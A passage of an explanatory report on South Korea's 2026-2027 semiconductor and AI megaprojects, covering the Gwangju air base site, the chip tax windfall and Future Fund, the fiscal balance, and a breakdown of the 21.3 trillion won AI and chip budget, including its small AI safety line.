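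The dispute over working hours also returned, after parliament had left the issue out of the semiconductor special act. In August the presidential office said that the success of the megaprojects did not directly depend on an exemption from the 52-hour week. In October the Democratic Party nevertheless introduced two versions of the special zone bill. Only one would exempt highly paid professionals and researchers from the limit, according to iNews24. Employers welcomed the exemption. The two main union federations demanded that the party withdraw it, along with a clause that would let companies keep workers on temporary contracts for four years instead of two.

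### The Gwangju air base

Conservative lawmakers objected to the southwestern fabs from the start. They said companies, not the government, should decide where to build, and doubted that the region had enough power, water, workers and suppliers. The southwest is also the Democratic Party's traditional stronghold, which made the choice look political to its opponents.

The government replied that the companies had helped to choose the site and that building in the southwest would not take anything away from Yongin. SK hynix likewise described its southwestern fabs as an addition to its existing plants. Samsung said it was considering Gwangju because it expected government support with electricity, water, staff and living conditions.

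On 6 July the presidential office chose Gwangju's airport, which the air force shares with civilian flights. The president's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, said the companies had called it the most suitable place in the region, Segye Ilbo reported. The site covers about 8.3 square kilometres. The state owns the land, which is already flat, so preparing it should take less time than usual.

But the air force has to leave first. Lee ordered the defence ministry to move the base's functions to other airfields by mid-2028. A permanent replacement at Muan, near the coast, is not due until the end of 2032.

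Defence specialists questioned this timetable at a seminar in parliament in September (권, 2026, *삼성·SK 호남 반도체…광주 군공항 '이전비용·한미협의·작전공백' 변수*). Kim Jae-beom of Yonsei University asked who would be responsible for national security if the compressed schedule went wrong. Lim Cheol-gyun of the Korea Research Institute for Strategy argued that the government should establish whether other bases could do the same job before setting a date.

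South Korea and the United States also have to agree on the return of about a fifth of the site, which American forces use alone or jointly with South Korea. South Korea then has to test the soil there and clean it. Yoon Young-dae, an adviser to the city of Daegu on moving military facilities, said that the clean-up of former American bases north of Seoul had taken at least four to five years. If Gwangju took as long, that part of the site would not be ready before 2032.

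That need not delay the first fab. The local government wants to begin with about 2.1 square kilometres that it can develop early, including land set aside for an ammunition depot. It plans to start preparing this land in 2027 and connect power and water by the end of 2028, with the first chips planned for June 2030, according to *SK는 부지·삼성은 속도 각기 다른 전략… 호남 반도체 투자 구체화* (이, 2026). The problems with the base are more likely to delay the other fabs.

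### Progress by November 2026

Samsung and SK hynix sent executives to inspect the Gwangju site in July. SK hynix asked for as much land as possible and held nine meetings with the local government by late September. Samsung said it would bring forward its preparations in the southwest. But as of August neither company had set a firm investment schedule. A presidential official said the companies would announce their timing once they had the land, while an industry source told 권 that they first needed detailed plans for power and water.

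Work moved faster in Chungcheong and the southeast. In August the government expected six companies to start building or expanding plants in Chungcheong in 2026, as part of projects worth 246 trillion won. It expected eight companies to do the same in the southeast, as part of projects worth 107 trillion won.

On 12 November Lee and Samsung's chairman attended a ground-breaking ceremony at the company's Onyang campus, and Samsung began three projects in Chungcheong that day. *중부 '착공', 서남 '부지'…메가프로젝트 이행 속도 갈린다* (안, 2026) reports that the 800 trillion won base in the southwest was still in preparation and that the air base remained the biggest uncertainty.

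## July and August 2026: the chip windfall and the Future Fund

On 13 July 2026, two weeks after the megaprojects briefing, President Lee chaired the government's annual fiscal strategy meeting. Park Hong-geun, the budget minister, told the meeting that national taxes would bring in more than 500 trillion won in 2027, about 100 trillion more than the government had planned. He promised a budget of more than 800 trillion won and a new fund to hold part of the extra money, according to 안's *정부, 내년 예산 800조+α 편성…3대 메가프로젝트 최우선* (2026). By 1 September the tax forecast had risen to 584.4 trillion won.

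### How chip profits reach the treasury

Most of the new money is corporate tax, which has a top rate of 25 per cent of profit. Large companies file a provisional return on their first-half profits at the end of August and pay by the end of September (이, 2026, *올해 초과세수 '50조원+α'⋯미래대응기금 얼마나 될까?*). They settle the rest the following spring, after closing their accounts for the year.

Suppose a chipmaker earns 100 trillion won in the first half of 2026 and 140 trillion in the second. At a 25 per cent tax rate, it pays 25 trillion in August and September 2026 and 35 trillion in spring 2027. The state's 2027 revenue from this tax therefore depends on profits from July 2026 to June 2027. When the government finished its forecast in August 2026, ten of those twelve months were still to come.

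The delay shows in the 2026 figures. By the end of July the government had collected 51.8 trillion won of corporate tax, only 4.4 trillion more than a year earlier, although chip profits had been rising sharply for months. By the end of September the increase was more than 51 trillion won, according to *반도체 호황에 9월까지 국세 95조 더 걷혀…법인세·증권거래세 큰 폭 증가* (권, 2026). Nearly all of it came in August and September, when companies paid tax on their first-half profits.

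Chip profits also raise income tax revenue, because employees pay tax on their bonuses. Companies can deduct bonuses from their taxable profit, which reduces their corporate tax. But the top rate of income tax is 45 per cent, so the state can collect more from a large bonus than it loses in corporate tax. Employers withhold the income tax when they pay the bonus, often early in the year after they earned the profit.

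The stock market boom adds a smaller amount. Investors pay a securities transaction tax when they sell shares, and a special tax for rural areas also rises with share trading. Revenue from both grew strongly in 2026. Higher consumer spending and imports brought in more value-added tax.

The finance ministry expects to collect 216.7 trillion won in corporate tax and 180 trillion won in income tax in 2027 (Park, 2026, *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*). Corporate tax would pass 200 trillion won for the first time and make up 37.1 per cent of national tax revenue.

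Much of the corporate tax would come from two companies. In April, KB Securities analyst Jae Gyun Lim estimated that Samsung Electronics would pay about 74.9 trillion won in 2027 and SK hynix 49.9 trillion, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix are keeping Korea afloat* (2026). Their combined payments would equal about 58 per cent of the ministry's corporate tax forecast and 21 per cent of all national taxes.

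Lim reached this rough estimate by assuming 2027 operating profits of 300 trillion won at Samsung and 200 trillion at SK hynix and taking about a quarter of each as tax. The calculation ignores the investment tax credits both companies can claim, and the fact that tax on profits from the second half of 2027 would not arrive until 2028. Even if the two companies paid half as much, they would still provide more than a tenth of the country's tax revenue.

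### The forecasts from July to September

| Date | Forecast of national tax revenue in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Before July 2026 | 402 to 421 trillion won, depending on the report |
| 13 July | More than 500 trillion |
| 25 August | Possibly more than 600 trillion, according to talk in and around the government |
| 1 September | 584.4 trillion |

The August figure, from 박 (2026) in *반도체 호황에 국세수입 600조원 넘나…내년 예산도 역대 최대 전망*, turned out slightly too high. The September proposal put total revenue, including pension contributions and other income, at 880.8 trillion won, 205.6 trillion or 30.4 per cent more than in the 2026 main budget, according to Financial News' *Lee administration to set record 821 trillion won budget next year* (2026). National taxes account for 194.2 trillion of that rise.

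The one-year increase of 194.2 trillion won, or 50 per cent, is measured from the 2026 main budget, which is a low starting point. On 30 September the finance ministry raised its estimate of 2026 tax revenue to a record 478.6 trillion won, 63.2 trillion more than it had expected when it drew up the supplementary budget in March, according to 최 (2026), in *[속보] 정부, 올해 63조 초과세수 전망…반도체 호황 영향*. The 2027 forecast is only 22 per cent higher than the new estimate.

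So nearly half of the rise should have happened by the end of 2026. This part is fairly safe, because the government needed to collect about 105 trillion won more than in 2025 to reach 478.6 trillion, and it had collected 95 trillion of that by the end of September. The remaining 106 trillion won of growth, from 2026 to 2027, depended on profits that the chipmakers had mostly not yet earned.

### What counts as extra tax revenue

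On 21 August the government announced that it would put extra tax revenue into the Future Fund. It expected the fund to start with more than 150 trillion won.

The calculation uses domestic taxes, which are all national taxes except customs duties and a few taxes with a fixed purpose. They normally make up 88 or 89 per cent of national tax revenue. The government works out how fast they have grown on average over the past ten years, about 6 per cent a year, and uses that rate to project a trend. It then subtracts the trend from its forecast:

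Extra tax revenue = forecast domestic taxes − ten-year trend

박 put the 2027 trend for domestic taxes at about 370 trillion won, which is close to the result of two years of 6 per cent growth from about 330 trillion in 2025. Adding the fund's inflow of 162.3 trillion won implies a forecast of about 532 trillion for domestic taxes, or 91 per cent of all national taxes. The share is higher than usual because corporate tax, a domestic tax, has grown faster than other taxes.

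If officials recalculate the trend each year from the latest ten years, the high revenue of 2026 and 2027 will raise it, and less of the same revenue will count as extra.

Until July the government called the windfall "excess tax revenue" instead of "extra revenue". Excess revenue is revenue above the budget forecast, and the government needs a supplementary budget to spend it, according to Segye Ilbo. Extra revenue is above the trend but already included in the forecast, so the government can assign it to the fund in the main budget. If its 2027 forecast were exactly right, the government would have 162.3 trillion won of extra revenue and no excess revenue that year.

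The fund can also receive excess revenue from earlier years. *반도체붐에 세수 '역대 최대'…미래기금에 56조 더 넣을 수 있어* (이, 2026) reports that the finance ministry estimated in September that about 56 trillion won of excess revenue from 2026 could go into the fund, separate from the 162.3 trillion won. The fund's final size in December was 201.5 trillion won.

### How the government planned to use the 162.3 trillion won

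The government wanted to spend a little over a quarter of the money in 2027 and keep most of the rest. Financial News' *53 Trillion Won for Youth Housing and Regional Growth* (2026) gave these amounts:

| Use | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Programmes in four areas | 45.4 |
| Reserves for those four areas | 7.5 |
| Replacing planned government bonds | 12.5 |
| General reserve | 96.9 |
| Total | 162.3 |

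Some reports put the amount held back at 116.9 trillion won, which is everything except the 45.4 trillion for programmes. Others put it at 109.4 trillion, which also excludes the 7.5 trillion of reserves for the four areas.

Each area has its own account within the fund. The four accounts add up to 52.9 trillion won, including their reserves:

| Account | Trillion won | Examples of new programmes |
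|---|---|---|
| Youth | 13.3 | Public rental housing (1.4 trillion), help with finding a first job (0.4 trillion) |
| Growth industries | 14.2 | The national AI model (4.7 trillion), a fund for stalled property developments (0.5 trillion) |
| Regions | 15.3 | Growth grants for regions (3.5 trillion), multipurpose community centres (1.5 trillion) |
| Education and talent | 10.1 | Internships that last a semester (0.5 trillion), full scholarships at national universities outside the capital (0.2 trillion) |

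The chip windfall therefore pays for the national AI model, which takes up a third of the growth account. The semiconductor special account is outside the Future Fund.

Park said that the general account and other funds already paid for areas such as welfare and defence, so the new fund could concentrate on these four. The government was not very strict in choosing programmes, though. Budget officials normally trim ministries' requests, but 125 of the fund's 131 spending programmes for 2027 either received at least as much as the ministries had asked for or were added by the government itself, according to 이's September article on excess revenue.

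The 12.5 trillion won for bonds lets the government sell fewer new bonds in 2027 than it had planned, but does not pay off old debt.

The government wanted a specialised agency to manage the reserves. Its bill allowed the fund to deposit the money with banks or buy securities, and any profit would go back into the fund. Vice minister Jo Yong-beom compared the fund to a dam, because it can hold back money that the government would otherwise have to spend within the year.

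Park also explained why the government would not use the whole windfall to pay off debt. It would have to borrow again when revenue fell, possibly at a higher interest rate, and he expected shares and bonds to earn more than the government pays in interest, according to Financial News' *Expansionary Fiscal Policy for 1–2 Years, Then a Gradual Slowdown* (2026).

Cash is useful in a downturn, but the higher return is not guaranteed. Samsung and SK hynix make up a large part of the South Korean stock market, so if the fund bought many domestic shares, their value could fall just when it needed to sell them.

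### When revenue falls below the trend

Suppose that in a later year the trend for domestic tax revenue is 420 trillion won, and the government has planned its spending on that basis. Chip prices then collapse, and only 380 trillion won comes in.

With the fund, the government could take 40 trillion won from the general reserve of 96.9 trillion instead of having to sell more bonds or cut spending during the year. That would leave 56.9 trillion in the reserve. A second year like this would reduce it to 16.9 trillion, and in a third year the government would have to borrow or make cuts. These figures exclude investment returns and any new payments into the fund.

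The managed fiscal balance would still worsen by 40 trillion won in the first year, because savings from an earlier year do not count as new revenue. But the national debt would not have to rise.

South Korea's tax revenue fell short of the budget forecast by about 56 trillion won in 2023, when the last glut of memory chips hit profits, and by about 31 trillion won in 2024. A reserve of 96.9 trillion won would have covered both shortfalls, with about 10 trillion won left over.

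The trend rule determines how much goes into the fund, but the government also wanted to be able to spend the reserve "when policy needs arise", without a supplementary budget, so the money could be gone before a bad year. Reviewers at parliament's finance committee warned that the plan gave the government too much freedom and parliament too little control, according to Segye Ilbo.

### Deficit and debt

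The government proposed the largest spending increase on record and still expected its finances to improve. 김 (2026), in *[2027 예산안]총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*, reported the official ratios in the last two rows:

| | 2026 main budget | 2027 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 675.2 trillion won | 880.8 trillion won |
| Total expenditure | 727.9 trillion won | 820.9 trillion won |
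| Revenue minus expenditure | −52.7 trillion won | +59.9 trillion won |
| Managed fiscal deficit | 3.9% of GDP | 0.1% of GDP |
| National debt | 51.6% of GDP | 48.3% of GDP |

The deficit shrinks because revenue grows by 205.6 trillion won and spending by only 93 trillion. The difference of 112.6 trillion turns a shortfall of 52.7 trillion into a surplus of 59.9 trillion. The managed balance excludes the social security funds' surpluses, which must come to about 63 trillion, so it still shows a deficit of about 3 trillion. Money the government puts into the Future Fund's reserve counts as revenue but not as spending, so saving it improves the balance.

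Nearly all of this improvement comes from the windfall. Without the 162.3 trillion won of extra revenue and the 45.4 trillion of programmes it pays for, the managed deficit would be about 120 trillion won, or a little under 4 per cent of GDP, about the same share as in the 2026 budget.

The debt ratio falls even though the debt itself grows, from about 1,410 trillion won in the 2026 main budget to 1,519.8 trillion in 2027. The extra tax revenue goes into the fund, so the general account still has to borrow to cover the rest of its spending. The government would save almost 100 trillion won and borrow a similar amount in the same year.

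But GDP grows faster than the debt. A debt of 1,519.8 trillion won at 48.3 per cent of GDP implies an economy of about 3,150 trillion won, compared with about 2,740 trillion in the 2026 budget. This growth alone would have lowered the ratio to about 45 per cent, while the new borrowing alone would have raised it to about 55 per cent.

Higher chip prices account for much of this growth. In July the government forecast that the economy would grow by 3.0 per cent in 2026 after inflation, but by 12.3 per cent in money terms, the fastest in about 30 years. In 나라경제's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026), Kim Gwi-beom, a finance ministry official, attributed the gap to higher chip prices and better terms of trade. When South Korea sells the same number of chips for more money, GDP in won rises and the debt ratio falls. A drop in chip prices would have the opposite effect.

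The 51.6 per cent ratio for 2026 also predates this forecast. With the higher GDP figure, it would already be much lower, so a large part of the improvement does not come from the 2027 budget.

The government does not expect the deficit to stay near zero, and its plan for 2030 is to keep the managed deficit within 3 per cent of GDP and the debt in the high 40s. Park said that spending growth would slow to 9 per cent, then 7 and then 5. Even 5 per cent is twice the increase in the 2025 budget. He was confident about revenue in 2027 and 2028, and said the government had made forecasts only for those two years.

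### The spending cuts

At the July meeting Park promised the government would not rely on the windfall alone. Ministries had to justify every programme from scratch. He wanted to cut discretionary spending, which the government can change from year to year, by 15 per cent, and mandatory spending, which follows from laws and formulas, by 10 per cent. A week later he gave a target of 50 trillion won, compared with 27 trillion the year before, according to Financial News' *Next Year's Budget Plan to Exceed 800 Trillion Won* (2026).

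In September the government announced savings of 107.2 trillion won, although Financial News put them at 108 trillion. Savings in discretionary spending alone were 38.6 trillion won, which the government achieved by ending about 2,100 programmes, more than a tenth of the total, and reducing others. It spent the money on its priorities instead, so the cuts did not make the budget smaller.

The remaining 68.6 trillion won of the 107.2 trillion is mandatory spending. About 32 trillion of it comes from a change to the grants that pay for local schools. Since 1972 the law has given education offices a fixed share of domestic taxes, most recently 20.79 per cent. The government wanted to replace this with a formula based on economic growth and the number of school-age children, which is falling.

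Under the old rule, schools would have received 20.79 per cent of about 532 trillion won in 2027, or around 111 trillion. The proposal gave them 78.9 trillion, according to the education ministry's budget announcement, 교육부 (2026). The government counted the 32 trillion difference as a saving. Schools would lose their automatic share of the chip boom, but they would not receive less than in 2026, because the government promised that the total would never fall from one year to the next.

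Most of the other roughly 37 trillion won of mandatory savings may be of the same kind. Local governments receive 19.24 per cent of domestic taxes, and the government was considering leaving the Future Fund's money out of that calculation. Excluding 162.3 trillion won would save about 31 trillion. The regions would get some of that back through the fund's 15.3 trillion won regional account, but the central government would have more say over how they spent it.

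The 38.6 trillion won is the better measure of how much the government cut from existing programmes, since most of the larger total seems to be money that schools and local governments would have received only because of the boom.

The 2027 proposal also included the last repayment for the bank rescues during the Asian financial crisis. In 1997 and 1998 many South Korean companies could not repay their loans, and the state borrowed heavily to keep banks open. In 2002 the government gave itself 25 years to pay off its share of the cost, and the 2027 payment would meet that deadline.

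## 1 September 2026: what the 21.3 trillion won would buy

On 1 September 2026 the cabinet approved the budget proposal, and several ministries published their parts of it the same day. The government put AI and chips first among five spending priorities. The share of total expenditure going to AI and chips would rise from about 1.5 per cent in 2026 to 2.6 per cent in 2027.

The budget ministry sorts government spending into 12 fields, such as welfare, education, defence, and research and development (R&D). AI is not one of them, so officials arrived at 21.3 trillion won by adding up programmes from many ministries under the heading "three megaprojects and AI". The money comes from ordinary ministry budgets, the semiconductor special account and the Future Fund.

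The same money can therefore appear in several totals. The 4.7 trillion won for the national AI model, for example, is part of the 21.3 trillion, the Future Fund's growth account and the science ministry's AI budget, so adding those three together would count it three times.

### How the total adds up

The main amounts come from two reports published that day. 서 (2026), in *12조 들여 모두의 AI·독자모델 개발, 반도체에 3조4천억… 인프라에 2조*, gave about 12 trillion won for AI models and services and 3.4 trillion for chips. 박 (2026), in *821조 슈퍼예산 편성...AI·반도체·청년 미래대응 집중*, gave the amounts for physical AI, data centres and infrastructure. In trillions of won, the parts are:

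| Part | 2027 proposal | Main ways of spending the money |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, services, research and training | 12.2 | Equity stakes, purchases, research contracts, grants |
| Semiconductors | 3.4 | Support for production sites, research contracts |
| Physical AI | 3.1 | Trials, research contracts, robot purchases |
| Power, water and industrial land | 2.1 | Public works, equity in state companies |
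| The data centre industry | 0.5 | A test laboratory, research contracts, help for exporters |
| Total | 21.3 | |

The 12.2 trillion won in the first row is the total minus the other four amounts. This is consistent with the reported figure of about 12 trillion.

According to *'초격차 성장' 821조 쏟는다* (손, 2026), officials thought the state should be both an early investor in new industries and an early customer for their products. This helps explain why so much of the money goes into equity stakes and purchases instead of ordinary grants. None of the main items is a loan, but companies can apply to borrow from the state through the separate National Growth Fund.

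The English headline of Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) wrongly put chips at 340 billion won and infrastructure at 200 billion, a tenth of the 3.4 trillion and 2 trillion in the Korean headline. Korean groups large numbers by ten thousands instead of thousands, so translators easily lose or add a zero. The English article's text has the correct amounts, including 2.6 trillion won for the semiconductor special account alone.

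박 lists the national AI model, at 4.7 trillion won, among the programmes that make up the 21.3 trillion, and without it the parts in the table would add up to only 16.6 trillion. Other reports gave the impression that the 4.7 trillion was in addition to the 21.3 trillion. The Chinese news site ifeng, for instance, wrote in November that South Korea would "also" invest this amount.

### Semiconductors

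The industry ministry would manage 2.1 trillion of the special account's 2.6 trillion won and spend it on chip research and the chip industry's facilities, according to *산업부 13.3조 '역대 최대'…반도체에 2.1조 투입* (박, 2026). Other ministries would manage the remaining 0.5 trillion.

The government also announced 1.5 trillion won for the new chip cluster in the southwest, the first instalment of 6 trillion over four years. This amount and the special account add up to 4.1 trillion won, but the plan includes only 3.4 trillion for chips. At least 0.7 trillion of the southwestern money must therefore be part of the special account, unless officials counted some of it as infrastructure.

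In his November speech, Lee gave a figure of 2 trillion won for production sites, covering the southwestern cluster and an earlier start for the fabs near Seoul (이, 2026, *李대통령, 국회서 820조 예산안 시정연설*). Subtracting the 1.5 trillion for the southwest leaves about 0.5 trillion for the Seoul area and any other sites.

These sums are small beside the 800 trillion won that Samsung and SK hynix plan to spend in the southwest. State support of 6 trillion won would add less than 1 per cent. It matters mainly because the state can use it to prepare a site before a company builds there.

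A smaller share would go to research. The government would raise spending on core chip technology from 461.2 billion won to 546.6 billion. Most funding of this kind is spent through research contracts, in which a ministry chooses a project and pays companies, universities or institutes to carry it out.

Two of the smaller projects address South Korea's weakness in chips other than memory:

- The government would spend 20 billion won on making Korean neural processing units (NPUs), chips designed only for AI, work better with Korean AI models and services. A company that wants to replace its Nvidia GPUs needs software that runs well on the new chip, and Korean NPU makers are small.
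- It would put 48 billion won into a shared research fab for compound semiconductors, which combine two or more elements and can handle higher voltages or frequencies than silicon. Companies would help to pay for the fab and could make and test prototypes there.

Another 90 billion won would fund what Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* calls a "full-stack reference" for Korean AI chips. This is a working system, from chip to finished service, that a manufacturer can show to customers. It should also reveal sooner if a chip does not suit buyers, which was a weakness of the earlier system-chip programmes.

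### Physical AI

Spending on physical AI would rise from 0.9 trillion won to 3.1 trillion, the fastest growth of any large part of the plan. The government wants to test the technology in eight fields: manufacturing, smart factories, construction, farming, defence, care, logistics and ports. It also plans to buy large numbers of Korean AI robots for public services, which would give their makers a first customer.

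Reports gave two very different amounts for the trials. According to Jun, budget minister Park Hong-geun spoke of 2.6 trillion won for demonstration projects in September. In a speech two months later, Lee gave a figure of only 0.5 trillion won for field trials in the eight fields.

The two figures describe different things. They add up to exactly 3.1 trillion won, so they may be the two parts of the physical AI budget. Or Park's figure may cover demonstration projects of every kind and already include the 0.5 trillion. In either case, the trials in the eight fields cost 0.5 trillion, and the physical AI budget as a whole is 3.1 trillion.

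The largest programme the government described would spend 290 billion won to record the work of skilled factory workers as data and use it to build AI tools for manufacturers. These workers often have tacit knowledge that they cannot write down, such as how a machine sounds shortly before it breaks. Another 120 billion won would go to AI factories and 55 billion to core technology. The government also plans training centres and a shared library of data for robots.

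These three programmes and the field trials come to less than 1 trillion won. The other 2 trillion is probably spread across many smaller projects in several ministries. Physical AI is the hardest part of the plan to judge because its total has more than tripled and most of the money is not tied to a large project.

### Data centres

The 0.5 trillion won for data centres would support South Korean companies that hope to supply servers, power equipment and cooling systems for the 8.4 gigawatts of data centres that SK, GS and Naver plan to build. It would not pay for the data centres themselves.

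Of this money, 66.8 billion won would pay for a 10-megawatt laboratory where suppliers can test their products under realistic conditions. The laboratory would have about a thousandth of the capacity in the companies' first phase. Research on equipment and cloud software would receive 154.5 billion won, and 21 billion would help 90 promising companies sell their products and find customers abroad.

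The test laboratory addresses an obstacle for new suppliers of cooling and power equipment. Data centre operators lose money whenever their servers stop, so they prefer equipment with a record of working. A new supplier cannot build that record until somebody buys its products.

### GPUs

The purchase of 10,000 GPUs for the national AI model is the most expensive item in the plan, at 3.85 trillion won, or 18 per cent of the 21.3 trillion. Another 800 billion won would buy training data and 25 billion would train specialists, bringing the programme to the 4.7 trillion that Lee announced.

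The government intends to provide this money as equity. It would take a stake in the project and share the profits if the model succeeds, according to 박's breakdown of the plan. With a grant, the companies would keep any profit. Taxpayers would still lose the money if the model finds no customers, and the stake would make the state a part-owner of a business it also regulates.

The price works out at 385 million won per GPU. In June the government agreed to pay about 200 million won each for an order that included some of the same Vera Rubin chips. The new price may be higher because it covers more of the servers, networking and running costs, or because the newest model makes up a larger share of the order.

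*과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다* (장, 2026) notes that the GPU purchases of 2026 had already drawn criticism because so much of the AI budget went to a foreign chip company and to the few South Korean companies large enough to run such projects. The same criticism applies to 2027, with nearly twice the money. Supporters answer that nobody can train a leading model without a large number of GPUs, and that South Korean companies cannot afford them alone. The purchase may be necessary for the model and still do little for smaller South Korean AI companies.

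### Power, water and land

The 2.1 trillion won for infrastructure would support all three megaprojects. 서's article in Financial News named these items, in billions of won:

| Item | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries and other measures to stabilise the grid | 610.8 | Investment support |
| Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) | 500 | Equity |
| Korea Water Resources Corporation (K-water) | 250 | Equity |
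| Land for long leases and a logistics centre at Saemangeum | 200 | Public works |
| Water supply for sites in the southwest and Chungcheong | 127.7 | Public works |
| Underground power lines and substations | 88.1 | Investment support |

They add up to about 1.78 trillion won, or 85 per cent of the infrastructure money.

KEPCO runs the national grid, and K-water manages dams and large pipelines. The government receives new shares for the 500 billion won it puts into KEPCO, which raises the company's capital from 3.2 trillion won to 3.7 trillion. KEPCO's legal limit on issuing bonds depends on its capital and reserves, so the new capital also lets it borrow more for power lines. This supports more construction than the state pays for directly, but KEPCO has to repay the bonds from its customers' electricity bills.

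Only 88.1 billion won goes directly into power lines and substations for new chip sites. A single high-voltage line can cost more than that. The plan therefore depends on KEPCO paying for most of the grid and finishing its lines much faster than it has in the past.

### Public services and training

The science ministry would manage 9.42 trillion won of AI spending in 2027. 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, divided it into four parts, in trillions of won:

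| Part of the science ministry's AI budget | 2027 proposal |
|---|---|
| Leading AI models and technology | 5.59 |
| AI services and their use | 1.86 |
| Training, public access and international cooperation | 1.17 |
| The three megaprojects | 0.80 |
| Total | 9.42 |

The first three parts total 8.6 trillion won. If all three are included in the 12.2 trillion won the government plans to spend on AI, other ministries would spend the remaining 3.6 trillion.

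The best-known new service is "AI for Everyone", a free chatbot and a set of AI agents for the whole population. At the end of August the ministry chose three groups of companies, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, to provide it. They must use Korean models. The ministry would pay them 250 billion won in 2027, including rent for about 2,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs.

Gong Jin-ho, who heads the ministry's AI policy planning division, said this would be enough for 10 million users a day. That would provide one GPU for every 5,000 daily users and cost the state about 25,000 won ($19) per daily user each year. That amount is realistic if most people ask a few short questions. Agents that do long tasks need far more computing power, so heavy use of agents could exhaust the budget well before the service reaches 10 million people.

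A new government team would hire AI developers from private companies to improve administration and public services. It would have 6.8 billion won for running costs. Funding for four regional research programmes would rise from 177 billion won to 334.5 billion. Each programme has its own specialities, such as robots and biotechnology around Daegu, or cars and energy in the southwest.

For training, the ministry wants to raise the number of AI-focused universities from 18 to 67. The budget for these universities would grow from 118 billion won to 185 billion, so the average per university would fall from about 6.6 billion won to 2.8 billion, although some of the new ones may join for only part of the year.

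The government also announced 2.1 trillion won for AI education for 3.9 million people, including pupils, students, job seekers and employees. That is about 540,000 won per person, which would pay for a short course but not a degree. 박 lists this money separately from the 21.3 trillion won. The two amounts probably overlap, since the science ministry counts its university programmes as AI spending.

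### Did the spending double?

The government calculates its 97.2 per cent increase from a 2026 base of 10.8 trillion won. The 2026 AI budget was smaller, at 10.1 trillion won in Lee's proposal and 9.93 trillion after parliament's cuts.

A comparison of AI spending alone gives a smaller rise. The science ministry said that its 9.42 trillion won was 57 per cent of all government spending on AI in 2027:

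9.42 trillion ÷ 0.57 = about 16.5 trillion won

The AI budget would grow by two-thirds, from 9.93 trillion won to about 16.5 trillion, if the ministries still count AI spending the same way. The science ministry's AI budget would rise by about 85 per cent and the other ministries' by nearly half.

The rest of the doubling comes from money that the government does not count as AI:

| Trillions of won | 2026 | 2027 | Increase |
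|---|---|---|---|
| AI budget | 9.9 | 16.5 | 66% |
| Other chip and infrastructure spending | 0.9 | 4.8 | More than fivefold |
| Three megaprojects and AI | 10.8 | 21.3 | 97% |

The second row is an estimate because it assumes the whole AI budget falls within the larger total. It is close to the published 2027 figures. Chips and infrastructure come to 5.5 trillion won in the government's plan, and some of the chip money, such as NPU research, would also count as AI spending.

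"Nearly double" is therefore correct for the megaprojects and AI together, but not for AI alone. The increase is probably measured from the 2026 main budget, so counting any AI money in the April 2026 supplementary budget would make it smaller.

### New money and new labels

A total can also grow because officials move old programmes under a new heading. The clearest way to test for this is to look at individual items. In trillions of won, the largest identifiable increases are:

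| Item | 2026 | 2027 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical AI | 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| GPUs | 2.08 | 3.85 | 1.77 |
| Southwestern chip cluster | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Training data for leading AI models | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| The data centre industry | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| AI for Everyone | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| New AI security projects | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Together these items grow by about 7 trillion won, or two-thirds of the total increase of 10.5 trillion. The zero for the southwestern cluster is an inference from the dates, since the government announced the cluster in June 2026, after the 2026 budget had passed.

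The increase for physical AI is the least certain, because South Korea already had many programmes for robots and automated factories that officials could have renamed. Even if all 2.2 trillion won of that increase came from relabelling, the other items would still have grown by 4.8 trillion won. Most of that 4.8 trillion is for things the state did not buy in 2026 or bought in much smaller amounts.

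The special account contains more old spending, because the state was already paying for chip research before the account existed. The industry ministry also cut about 1.5 trillion won from programmes it considered weak or inefficient and moved the money to its priorities, including chips and AI. Such money is new to the companies that receive grants, but for taxpayers it replaces other spending.

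Spending on GPUs rises by 85 per cent, but the number of chips falls by a third, from 15,000 to 10,000. The newer chips are much faster, so total computing power should still increase, by an amount that depends on which model the government buys.

### Research and next-generation technologies

The 39.5 trillion won for R&D is one of two larger amounts in the budget that are easy to confuse with the 21.3 trillion won. It covers all government research, from medicine to space, and would grow by 11.2 per cent, more slowly than the budget as a whole.

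Some of this research belongs to the megaprojects, and Money Today put that part at 5.8 trillion won, up from 4.9 trillion in 2026. That increase of 0.9 trillion is small next to the extra 10.5 trillion for the megaprojects and AI, so most of the new money would go to chips, data, shares and infrastructure rather than new research.

Scientists also had reason to be disappointed that R&D would remain below 5 per cent of total expenditure, and some feared that the focus on AI would come at the expense of basic research. Gu Hyuk-chae, the first vice minister of science, replied that funding for basic research would still rise from about 3 trillion won.

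The other amount is 62.8 trillion won for "future growth engines", the government's second priority. It covers new industries that might one day matter as much to South Korea as chips, along with energy, start-ups and support for small companies. Under this priority, Say Hi Korean's *2027년 예산안 820조 9000억 원···AI·반도체·미래성장 투자로 경제성장 총력* (2026), which reprints a government news article, lists 41.4 trillion won for advanced industries and 15 trillion for ten strategic technologies, such as nuclear fusion, small reactors, quantum computing and biotechnology.

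The 62.8 trillion won partly overlaps with the 21.3 trillion, although the government presents them as separate. 박 places the whole R&D budget within the growth engines, and that budget includes the 5.8 trillion won of research for the megaprojects. AI is also one of the ten strategic technologies and receives 4.1 trillion won of research money as such. Adding the two totals would therefore overstate South Korea's planned spending on new technology.

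### AI safety and the AI Basic Act

The science ministry would increase funding for its AI safety technology programme from 7.9 billion won to 15.2 billion, or about $11 million. The percentage increase is close to that of the whole plan. The programme would receive 0.07 per cent of the 21.3 trillion won, which is less than the price of 40 of the new GPUs.

Protection against cyberattacks would get far more. According to 장, the ministry planned three new projects:

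- 70 billion won to help small companies defend themselves against attacks that use AI
- 55 billion won for an "AI cyber shield dome", a research project on defence technology
- 50 billion won for the data and facilities needed to train security models

This and a smaller programme for building security into AI products come to 182 billion won, 12 times the amount for safety research. Security and safety overlap, but most of the security money is for stopping human attackers. Safety research also covers whether an AI system will behave as its developers intend when nobody is attacking it.

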